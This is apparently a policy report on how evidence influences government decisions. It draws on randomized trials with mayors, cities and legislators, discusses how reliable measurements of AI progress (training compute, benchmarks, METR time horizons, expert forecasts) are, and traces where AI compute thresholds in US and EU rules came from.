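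Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were using reminder letters. A mayor's attendance raised the chance that the municipality used them by about 10 percentage points.

The 10.3 points are the effect of attending. Mayors who attended were younger and more likely to have a degree than those who stayed away, so the researchers could not simply compare them with everyone else. They compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, and scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who never came. Because 37.9% of invited mayors attended, the effect of being invited was about 4 points. For every 1,000 mayors invited, about 380 would attend and about 40 municipalities would adopt a policy that they would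 not have adopted otherwise. An organisation that can issue invitations but can't make people come should plan around the 4-point figure.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the effect of attending could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to about 21 points. Mayors' and tax officials' answers gave similar estimates, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

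It is less clear that the research findings caused the change. Hjort and colleagues found that attendance gave both mayors and tax officials more accurate beliefs about the letters more than a year later, so the information had spread inside the town hall. But they acknowledge that some mayors may have learned only that reminder letters existed. They also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well. That matters for Epoch AI and the International AI Safety Report, which supply evidence but no recommendations, because neutral data would have influenced the mayors less if they were responding mainly to a trusted body's advice.

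The Brazilian mayors learned about trials that others had run elsewhere, but *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines what governments do with evidence from their own residents. It follows up 73 trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that uses findings from psychology to improve government services. Each trial tested a low-cost change to a letter, email or other message, such as clearer wording on a notice about an unpaid fine. City staff had helped design the messages, had usually dealt with legal and political objections in advance, and had received the results in a short report and a presentation.

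These cities went on to use the tested message in 20 of the 73 cases (27%), which suggests that strong evidence is not enough to make officials act. The rate varied with features of the trial and the city.

| Feature | Adoption with it | Adoption without it |
|---|---|---|
| The city already sent a message of this kind | 67% | 12% |
| The effect was in the largest third (compared with the smallest third) | 38% | 17% |
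| The city's original contact still worked there | 33% | 19% |
| The city had a larger population | 32% | 22% |
| The result was positive and statistically significant (compared with positive but not significant) | 30% | 25% |
| An outside body had certified the city as "data-driven" | 30% | 24% |

Adoption rose with the size of the effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 73 trials, the study could easily have missed a moderate influence, so strong evidence may well help somewhat. The strength of the evidence clearly mattered much less than whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial.

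DellaVigna and colleagues favour organisational inertia as the explanation. When a city already sends a letter, someone is responsible for it and can easily change the wording, whereas a new letter needs someone to take it on. Cities that did not adopt a new message mostly sent nothing instead. Of the 52 new messages, 23 had produced a clear improvement, but the cities kept only six of the 52, so they dropped at least 17 that worked. The gap in adoption between new and existing messages was just as large online as on paper, which suggests that printing and postage were not the main obstacle. The gap also appeared within individual cities, so it isn't just a difference between well-run and badly run ones. However, the researchers did not randomly choose which messages were new, so an unmeasured difference between new and existing messages could explain part of the gap.

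Forgetfulness doesn't seem to have been the cause, since 14 of the 15 city contacts who mentioned the results years later remembered them correctly. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, the employees put a high value on leaders making it a priority and rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as least helpful.

Before publishing the results, the researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of similar units, to predict them. The forecasters predicted an overall adoption rate of 32%, which was nearly right. But they overestimated how much the strength of the evidence mattered, and they expected an existing message to raise adoption by 11 points, when the actual difference was 55. So people who produce evidence may misjudge what leads others to use it.

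An adoption rate of 27% is not unusual. DellaVigna and colleagues compare it with a study of 41 innovations funded by the US aid agency, 24% of which grew to reach more than a million people. In a study of 633 policy experiments in China, by contrast, the central government extended 54% to the whole country. Even so, DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that low adoption left the US cities with about a third of the improvement they would have had if they had adopted every message that worked.

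### Evidence inside a legislature

Mayors and city departments can often act alone, but much of the important law on AI will have to pass through legislatures. In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran a trial with 96 offices in the US Congress and 226 researchers who studied children and families. Trained staff met with each office in the treatment group to find out what it was working on and what it needed to know, then arranged meetings with researchers who had the right expertise. The other offices received only publicly available research materials.

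After the programme, the offices in the treatment group valued research 7% more than the control group as a way to understand issues (which Weiss calls conceptual use). They did not value it any more for settling particular decisions (instrumental use) or for defending positions they already held (symbolic use).

The treated offices also wrote bills differently. Over six months, 23% more of them than of the other offices introduced bills on children and families that referred to research. They were no more likely to introduce bills on these subjects overall, so the programme seems to have affected how offices wrote bills rather than how many offices wrote them. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and Crowley and colleagues counted a bill as using research even if it only called for a study. The trial shows that personal help can bring research into the drafting of laws, but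 not whether this improves the laws.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment that measured something closer to a vote. For the experiment, Adam Zelizer worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a southern US state. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he met about 75 legislators and had prepared briefings on 16 bills they were actually considering. The experiment randomly assigned which bills each legislator heard about.

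The briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor the bills (add their names as official supporters). According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, the effect spread to legislators who shared an office with those who had been briefed. The same interview series covers Christian Fong's work on members of the US Congress who joined a new committee mid-term. Their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects, apparently because the allies now had a better-informed colleague to follow.

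If information spreads this way, counting only the people who attend a briefing underestimates its reach, and it would make sense to focus on the few legislators whom others already consult about technology. But colleagues may pass on a conclusion without the reasons or uncertainty behind it. For example, someone might hear over lunch that AI can now do two hours of work, but not hear the success rate attached to METR's measurement.

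### What the successes had in common

In the experiments that changed behaviour, officials could act easily and on their own authority. A mayor can order a reminder letter, and a legislator can cosponsor a bill or cite a study in one. Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly for this reason, and warn that mayors might respond differently to a policy that was expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive. None of these experiments tested such a policy, so there is no good estimate of how much the effect would shrink.

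The officials also met someone in person. The contrast with Kalla and Porter's dashboard is striking but not a fair comparison, because the mayors had already travelled to a convention to learn about governing. The trial in Congress is better evidence for personal contact, since its control group also received research but had no meetings. But contact is clearly not sufficient, as the US cities worked closely with the Behavioural Insights Team for months and still dropped most of the new messages.

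Trust in the messenger probably matters, but none of these researchers varied it. The Brazilian session carried the names of the mayors' own confederation and of Columbia and Harvard universities, and Zelizer represented a caucus inside the legislature. Hjort and colleagues note that officials might respond differently to findings from a think tank or the media.

Fit with existing work is the explanation with the strongest quantitative support. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, they again estimated a larger effect in places that already sent some kind of message to taxpayers, although they add that another model could explain this. It may also have helped that the mayors were about to take office and that the session addressed their request for ways to raise revenue.

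### From reminder letters to AI policy

Some decisions about AI resemble the reminder letter, in that officials can use new evidence in work they already do. Suppose a regulator must review a compute threshold every year. It already has the staff, the legal power and a deadline, so it could easily use a good estimate of how many developers each threshold would cover. Similarly, an agency that already tests AI models could use new evidence about which abilities are growing fastest to decide what to test next.

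A government with no AI law is like a city that has never sent the letter. It would first have to write the law, find a majority for it, set up or choose a regulator and hire people who understand the technology. The cities in the study adopted only 12% of new messages, even though these would have cost very little and faced no organised opposition. A licensing system for frontier AI companies would cost far more and have powerful opponents, so 12% is, if anything, too high an estimate of how often evidence alone would lead to one.

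AI trend information also differs from what the mayors received. They learned that a particular action worked, and roughly how well. Trend information mostly describes a problem or an opportunity, and officials must work out the response themselves. An official who learns that time horizons have doubled again may be more worried but have no better idea what to do. After their meetings, the congressional offices placed more value on understanding an issue better, which is closer to what trend information offers, but the trial could not show whether that understanding later led to better laws. Governments have not run randomised trials of AI licensing, so officials cannot be given trial results for it.

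Partisanship may also be a growing obstacle. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) examines whether AI, which at first seemed a bipartisan subject, was becoming a partisan one between 2019 and 2022, when US states considered more than 150 pieces of legislation on AI and algorithms. The survey of local officials gives some reason for optimism, because the gap between the parties halved between 2022 and 2023. Support for AI regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. This shift was also larger than any that researchers produced in the experiments. The survey can't show what caused it, but ChatGPT was released between the two waves. Events and public attention may move officials much further than a briefing can, in which case a briefing matters mainly for what officials do after their views have shifted.

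The number of officials involved is another difference. Raising adoption by 4 points across a thousand municipalities reliably produces about 40 changes. A briefing that wins over four more legislators out of every hundred usually changes nothing, because most votes are not that close. When one minister or agency head makes the decision, there is no average to rely on, and the outcome depends on that person's beliefs, allies and schedule. A small chance of changing such a decision could still matter a lot, but nobody has measured that chance, and it can't be estimated from the tax-letter results.

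An experiment in Pakistan suggests that information about AI can at least influence public spending. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, randomly assigned senior officials to educational workshops on AI. The workshops made the officials more willing to adopt AI and affected policy choices such as how much money they allocated to digital services. Citizens also rated the trained officials' efforts more highly, particularly on land disputes. The researchers separately assigned some officials to material that campaigned for fairness in AI, which reduced their willingness to adopt AI and their funding for digital services.

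Officials who learned about AI from different angles moved in opposite directions. The experiment concerned whether to use AI in government, not how to control dangerous systems, and it doesn't show which group made better decisions. But it means that whoever selects the facts has considerable influence over the result. Even a neutral organisation that recommends nothing has to choose what to measure and what to put at the top of its newsletter.

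The closest evidence on AI risk itself is the experience of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI. Its report *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes more than 150 meetings that its author held with UK parliamentarians from different parties and their teams between September 2024 and February 2026. The number of meetings shows that many politicians will make time for the subject, a better response than Kalla and Porter had to their dashboard. But there was no control group. Parliamentarians who accept such a meeting may already be worried, and some of those who later spoke up about AI might have done so anyway.

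An organisation in this position could learn much more with little extra work. It can't meet everyone at once, so it could list the parliamentarians it wants to meet, choose at random whom to approach in the first six months, and approach the rest later. It could then compare the questions, speeches and amendments of everyone it had approached, including people who declined to meet, with those of the parliamentarians still waiting. To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the visit, it could present measurements of AI progress alongside the policy proposal in half of the meetings and the proposal alone in the other half.

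## Is the information about AI trends reliable enough to act on?

The Brazilian mayors learned about reminder letters from randomised trials. Nobody can run a trial on the pace of AI progress, so the people who measure it work from company announcements, test scores and expert opinion, all of which can mislead. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that outsiders had typically overestimated the training compute of its models, one of the most widely used measures in the field.

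### Estimating training compute from outside

Companies rarely publish how many operations they use to train a model, so outsiders work it out from clues. They can start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips, the useful operations each chip performs per second and the length of the training run. Or they can start from the model, with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

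Most leading models' parameter counts (how many adjustable numbers the model contains) and token counts (how many fragments of text it is trained on) are not public. Analysts therefore guess a model's size from the price of using it or from how many obscure facts it can recall. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes the second method, along with other ways of probing models, and warns that there are few public figures to check such estimates against.

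Small errors in these guesses multiply. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The earlier guess assumed 650 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for any one token) and 120 tokens of training text for each. Nesov now thinks 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each are more likely, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Because the amount of text grows with the number of parameters, an error in that number is squared in the total. If the new guess is right, the old one overstated the active parameters by 44% and the text per parameter by a factor of two, which made the total about four times too high.

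Nesov was responding to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, the figure includes the later stages of training. Nesov points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

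A company's total spending is an even weaker clue to the size of its models. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent almost $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Most of the money must go on other things, such as serving customers and running experiments.

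### Why compute is a poor proxy for ability

Even an exact compute figure would be a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it used to be. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the efficiency of the Claude models to rapid progress in algorithms. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now take about 10²⁶, which some laws use as a threshold.

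backslashN called this really bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because a dangerous model might come from a cluster too small to monitor. Nesov thought it depended on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, which may still be more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither of them knows, and the companies that do know have published little about their largest models.

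In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen after the first stage of training. Lower is better, and the loss falls with better algorithms as well as extra compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who was unsure that it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone.

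Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code, among other things. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but according to Radar Digital they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a wider gap between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 although their losses were also about the same.

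The two kinds of measure can also show different rates of progress. METR estimates that loss has fallen four to ten times faster in OpenAI's models since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of what the models can do have not sped up nearly as much. Researchers have not agreed on why. Kaplan adds that a limit on loss would give companies an incentive to do more reinforcement learning, so loss would probably become less informative once governments or companies started to enforce the limit.

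Compute is still useful to track. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a government that wants to know which countries could train large models should count chips. But finding out what a particular model can do requires testing it.

### Benchmarks and the indices built from them

Benchmarks can't show which model is better when the models get nearly everything right. In the spring of 2026, sceptics argued that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons for the confusion. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, and both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

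The highest possible score on a benchmark may be well below 100%. ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, gives a model a known software flaw and asks it to run code of its own choosing on the target. Its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. A reader who didn't know that might think a score of 65% is mediocre when it could be close to the maximum.

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, a method that also lets it score a model that has taken only some of the tests, as the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. In a simple version of the method, a model with capability C gets this score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

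score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 1, a model one point below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, and a model one point above it scores 73%. On a benchmark four points easier, the same models score 95% and 99%, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide the difference. The index can still separate the models if it includes the harder benchmark, but if every available benchmark is too easy, the index saturates too.

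The units of such an index have no natural meaning, so gaining points twice as fast doesn't mean becoming useful twice as fast. Scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. Stewart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, but Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, gives its score on Anthropic's version as 179.4. Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and according to *Epoch AI*, another page of the same online notes, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Lifland also notes that Kaplan's post mentions an unreleased model with a score of 186.3. Comparing that score with Epoch's 174 would suggest a lead of about 12 points over the public model, but the lead on Anthropic's own scale is about seven.

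Epoch AI, whose mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had funding from OpenAI, announced an initiative to audit benchmarks in October 2026.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is measured in hours of work, which everyone understands, rather than in arbitrary units. But the tasks differ in more than length. Short tasks, such as searching the web, tend to be easy and need little specialised knowledge, while long ones often involve machine learning code. The essay *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* therefore calls the result a mixture of several abilities. A model might improve its score by learning more about machine learning without getting better at staying on course during a long task.

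The trend is also less settled than a smooth curve suggests. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, and speculated, based on only six models, that progress might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, later data confirmed the speedup and put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold in a year at the old rate and more than tenfold at the new one. Over three years, that becomes 35-fold versus about 1,200-fold, so a planner who relied on the first estimate would have correctly expected growth but badly underestimated it.

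Media coverage drops some of the precision before the public sees the chart. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) described AI as "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The chart shows only that, over that period, models become able to complete, at a stated success rate, software tasks that take people twice as long.

### The forecasting record

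Experts can consider evidence that benchmarks don't capture, such as investment plans or obstacles to adoption. But the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute has said that both experts and superforecasters have often underestimated progress in AI's abilities.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on existential risk. Among other things, they estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put it at 2.3% and experts at 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

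One such miss proves little, because events with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 tries. The institute now also runs LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who make regular forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders suggested when they warned that superintelligence was imminent.

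The panel's forecasts for the near future have looked low too. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel predicted the longest task, on METR's measure, that any AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

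The same experts expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Their two median forecasts imply that the horizon, which had been doubling every few months, would double only about once every three years after 2026. Progress might slow that much, but the experts would need a strong reason to expect it.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold level by 2025 (made in 2022) | 8.6% | 2.3% | Reached in July 2025 |
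| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 (made in spring 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Eight-hour tasks at 80% success (made in spring 2026) | 2030 | 2028 | – |
| Artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 (made in spring 2026) | 2050 | 2047 | – |

In the last row, the panel defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Just one occupation where AI fell short could delay this milestone for years after AI had transformed most others, so 2050 is not a forecast of when AI becomes dangerous.

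The dates also apply only if the milestone is reached this century, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Someone who gave all the median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 (25% of 80%) and 40% by 2050 (50% of 80%).

Strictly, the question was whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Such wording is easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report after readers found an error in how it presented a question that asked panellists to predict a later judgement, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

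A median also hides how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An official who consulted one expert instead of the panel could get a very different answer.

There isn't enough evidence to calculate how far an official should adjust for the low forecasts. The misses involve mathematics and software, where computers can often check the answer, and forecasts about jobs or economic growth may not have the same bias. People also remember surprises better than accurate predictions. The panel has started to adjust on its own. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. At the least, an official should treat an early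 date as more likely than the panel's median suggests, and shouldn't see a distant median as a reason to wait.

### Who holds the data

AI companies hold the best evidence about how fast AI is progressing. In the autumn of 2026, METR got rare access to some of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

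METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true rate was nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

That range is wide because the estimate depends on the method. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the noise within one method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

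Outsiders can't settle the matter, because they haven't seen much of the most informative evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, and METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement, which takes more trust than accepting a figure it reports.

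An earlier episode shows how much can depend on what a company chooses to publish. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have informed readers much better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

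Private data can also be weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size, the framing of the survey and its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview, by contrast, used only public evidence. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

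Epoch AI could not clearly determine whether Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at finding software flaws. Across 21 organisations, including some that had used the model, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and earlier models might have found the same flaws for the same money. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

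Sceptics can check this reasoning because the review lists each benchmark and the source of its scores, whereas only Anthropic and METR can check the finding about research speed. But many of the scores came from the companies' own documents, so the evidence was public but not independent. Epoch also published it late, on June 11, more than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and two days after Anthropic released a successor.

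Governments can avoid some of this delay by testing models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023, tested Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Companies could also publish more data on a regular schedule. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. As long as such reporting is voluntary, though, a company can stop when the results would embarrass it.

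### Which decisions need exact figures

An official can check whether an estimate is accurate enough for a decision by comparing the best action under the lowest and highest credible values. If the best action is the same, a more precise estimate would not improve the decision.

Epoch's staff thought that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, organisations would have to fix software flaws much faster. That advice is the same whether the model was three months ahead of the trend or thirteen. Or suppose a law takes three years to pass and enforce. If the whole field were moving at the speeds METR considers possible for Anthropic, those three years would bring as much progress as four years at the old pace, or nine. Either way, legislators would be unwise to write today's benchmarks into the law, and a government without technical staff should start hiring.

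Exact figures matter when a rule depends on a precise threshold. If a safety policy takes effect once a company's models improve twice as fast as they used to, METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is too uncertain to show whether the company has reached that point. Policy writers could specify in advance how to treat uncertainty, for instance by acting when the upper end of the interval reaches the threshold. They would sometimes act too early, but that is the better mistake if waiting could be catastrophic and acting early does little harm.

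Compute thresholds are also strict cutoffs, so an estimate that is off by a factor of four can put a model on the wrong side. Averaging several outside estimates won't help if they all rest on the same wrong assumptions about model size. But a developer knows how much compute it used, and a law can require it to report the figure. Outside estimates would then matter mainly while officials are drafting the law and need to know roughly how many developers it will cover.

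## Has it changed what governments do about AI?

Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* lists "a direct impact on government policies" among the organisation's achievements that year. As evidence, Epoch reports that it supported the work of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the department discussed its research in a paper on frontier AI, and that it submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on language models. These examples show that officials had access to Epoch's work, but they don't identify a policy that changed.

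To show that it influenced a government, an organisation needs to point to a decision that followed its information, a trace of the information in that decision, and a reason to think the government would otherwise have decided differently or later. A citation or a briefing can provide the trace, but not the other two. The last is the hardest to show, because we can't observe what governments would have done in 2023 without Epoch's work. The best available evidence is usually the timing of the decision, what else the officials knew, and what they were planning before they received the information.

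### Where the compute thresholds came from

Compute thresholds are a good place to look for influence, because choosing one sensibly requires a rough idea of how much compute existing models used.

| Rule | Threshold | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ operations | Enforcement for general-purpose models began in August 2026 |
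| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of $100 million | The governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | It took effect in January 2026 |

In the EU, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable and so poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can still try to show that its model poses no such risk (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

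It isn't clear who chose 10²⁵, or why. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a Joint Research Centre study with the same title as Heim and Koessler's paper, says only that legislators "likely" wanted to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. Heim and Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, both co-wrote the study. If two of the people who know this subject best had to infer the reason, probably no public record traces the number to Epoch's data or anyone else's.

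Epoch could still plausibly have influenced the Act through the Joint Research Centre, which had given scientific support to the legislative process since 2020 and worked with Epoch in 2023, the year negotiators agreed on the Act. Setting a threshold near the largest models required outside estimates of training compute, and Epoch maintained one of the best-known collections of them. Its data may well have made the threshold easier to write. But the companies could have given legislators similar figures, so it is hard to say that the law would have been different without Epoch.

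The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, now cites a 2024 Epoch estimate to explain that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Epoch published the estimate after negotiators had settled on the threshold, so it can't have influenced their choice. This use is symbolic but harmless, since the estimate helps readers understand which companies the rule affects.

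US President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023, requiring companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called that threshold arbitrary. *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press story published by KSL, reports that the people who wrote such rules accepted the number as an imperfect starting point for separating the best existing models from a more powerful next generation. It also reports that no publicly available model had yet reached the threshold proposed in California's SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, defended 10²⁶ as a way to exempt models that testing had already shown to be incapable of critical harm.

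A drafter with that aim needs to know roughly how large the biggest existing models are, and can then add a margin. The data doesn't need to be very precise, because an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two or three would probably have led to the same power of ten.

Trend data could also do little to settle the main objection to these rules. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, replied that compute was by general consensus the best measure available. Epoch's charts show that models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, but they don't show how dangerous a model becomes at a particular level of compute.

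Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and any influence on it would have ended then if California had not kept the order's compute threshold in SB 53. From 2027, SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including its definition of a frontier model. Officials use new evidence most readily in work they already do, so this review is a much better opportunity to present trend data than a briefing about a law that doesn't exist yet.

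### A revision that trend data recommended

The EU's threshold is the best test of whether trend data can change a law after it passes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the threshold is static, while the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening all of it, but the AI Act contains no formula for doing so. If frontier training compute had kept growing four- to fivefold a year, by August 2026 it would have been roughly 40 to 70 times a threshold set at the frontier in December 2023.

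Outsiders warned about this early. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected. Clark guessed that very few US companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, roughly the cost of 10²⁶ operations. Many companies, including France's Mistral, had probably spent more than $10 million, the approximate cost of 10²⁵.

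Later forecasts estimated the size of the problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated how much compute would be available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. It forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to make forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates across all three ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

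The number of models matters because someone has to check them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. That would be more than one person per model if there were 25 models, but each person would be responsible for about 56 models if there were 2,007.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also recommended reviewing it twice a year to account for how many models it covered, how much recent models had improved, and how much more efficient training had become. They acknowledged that these considerations can conflict. A regulator with few staff may want a higher threshold, but better algorithms let developers reach dangerous abilities with less compute,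 which is a reason to lower it.

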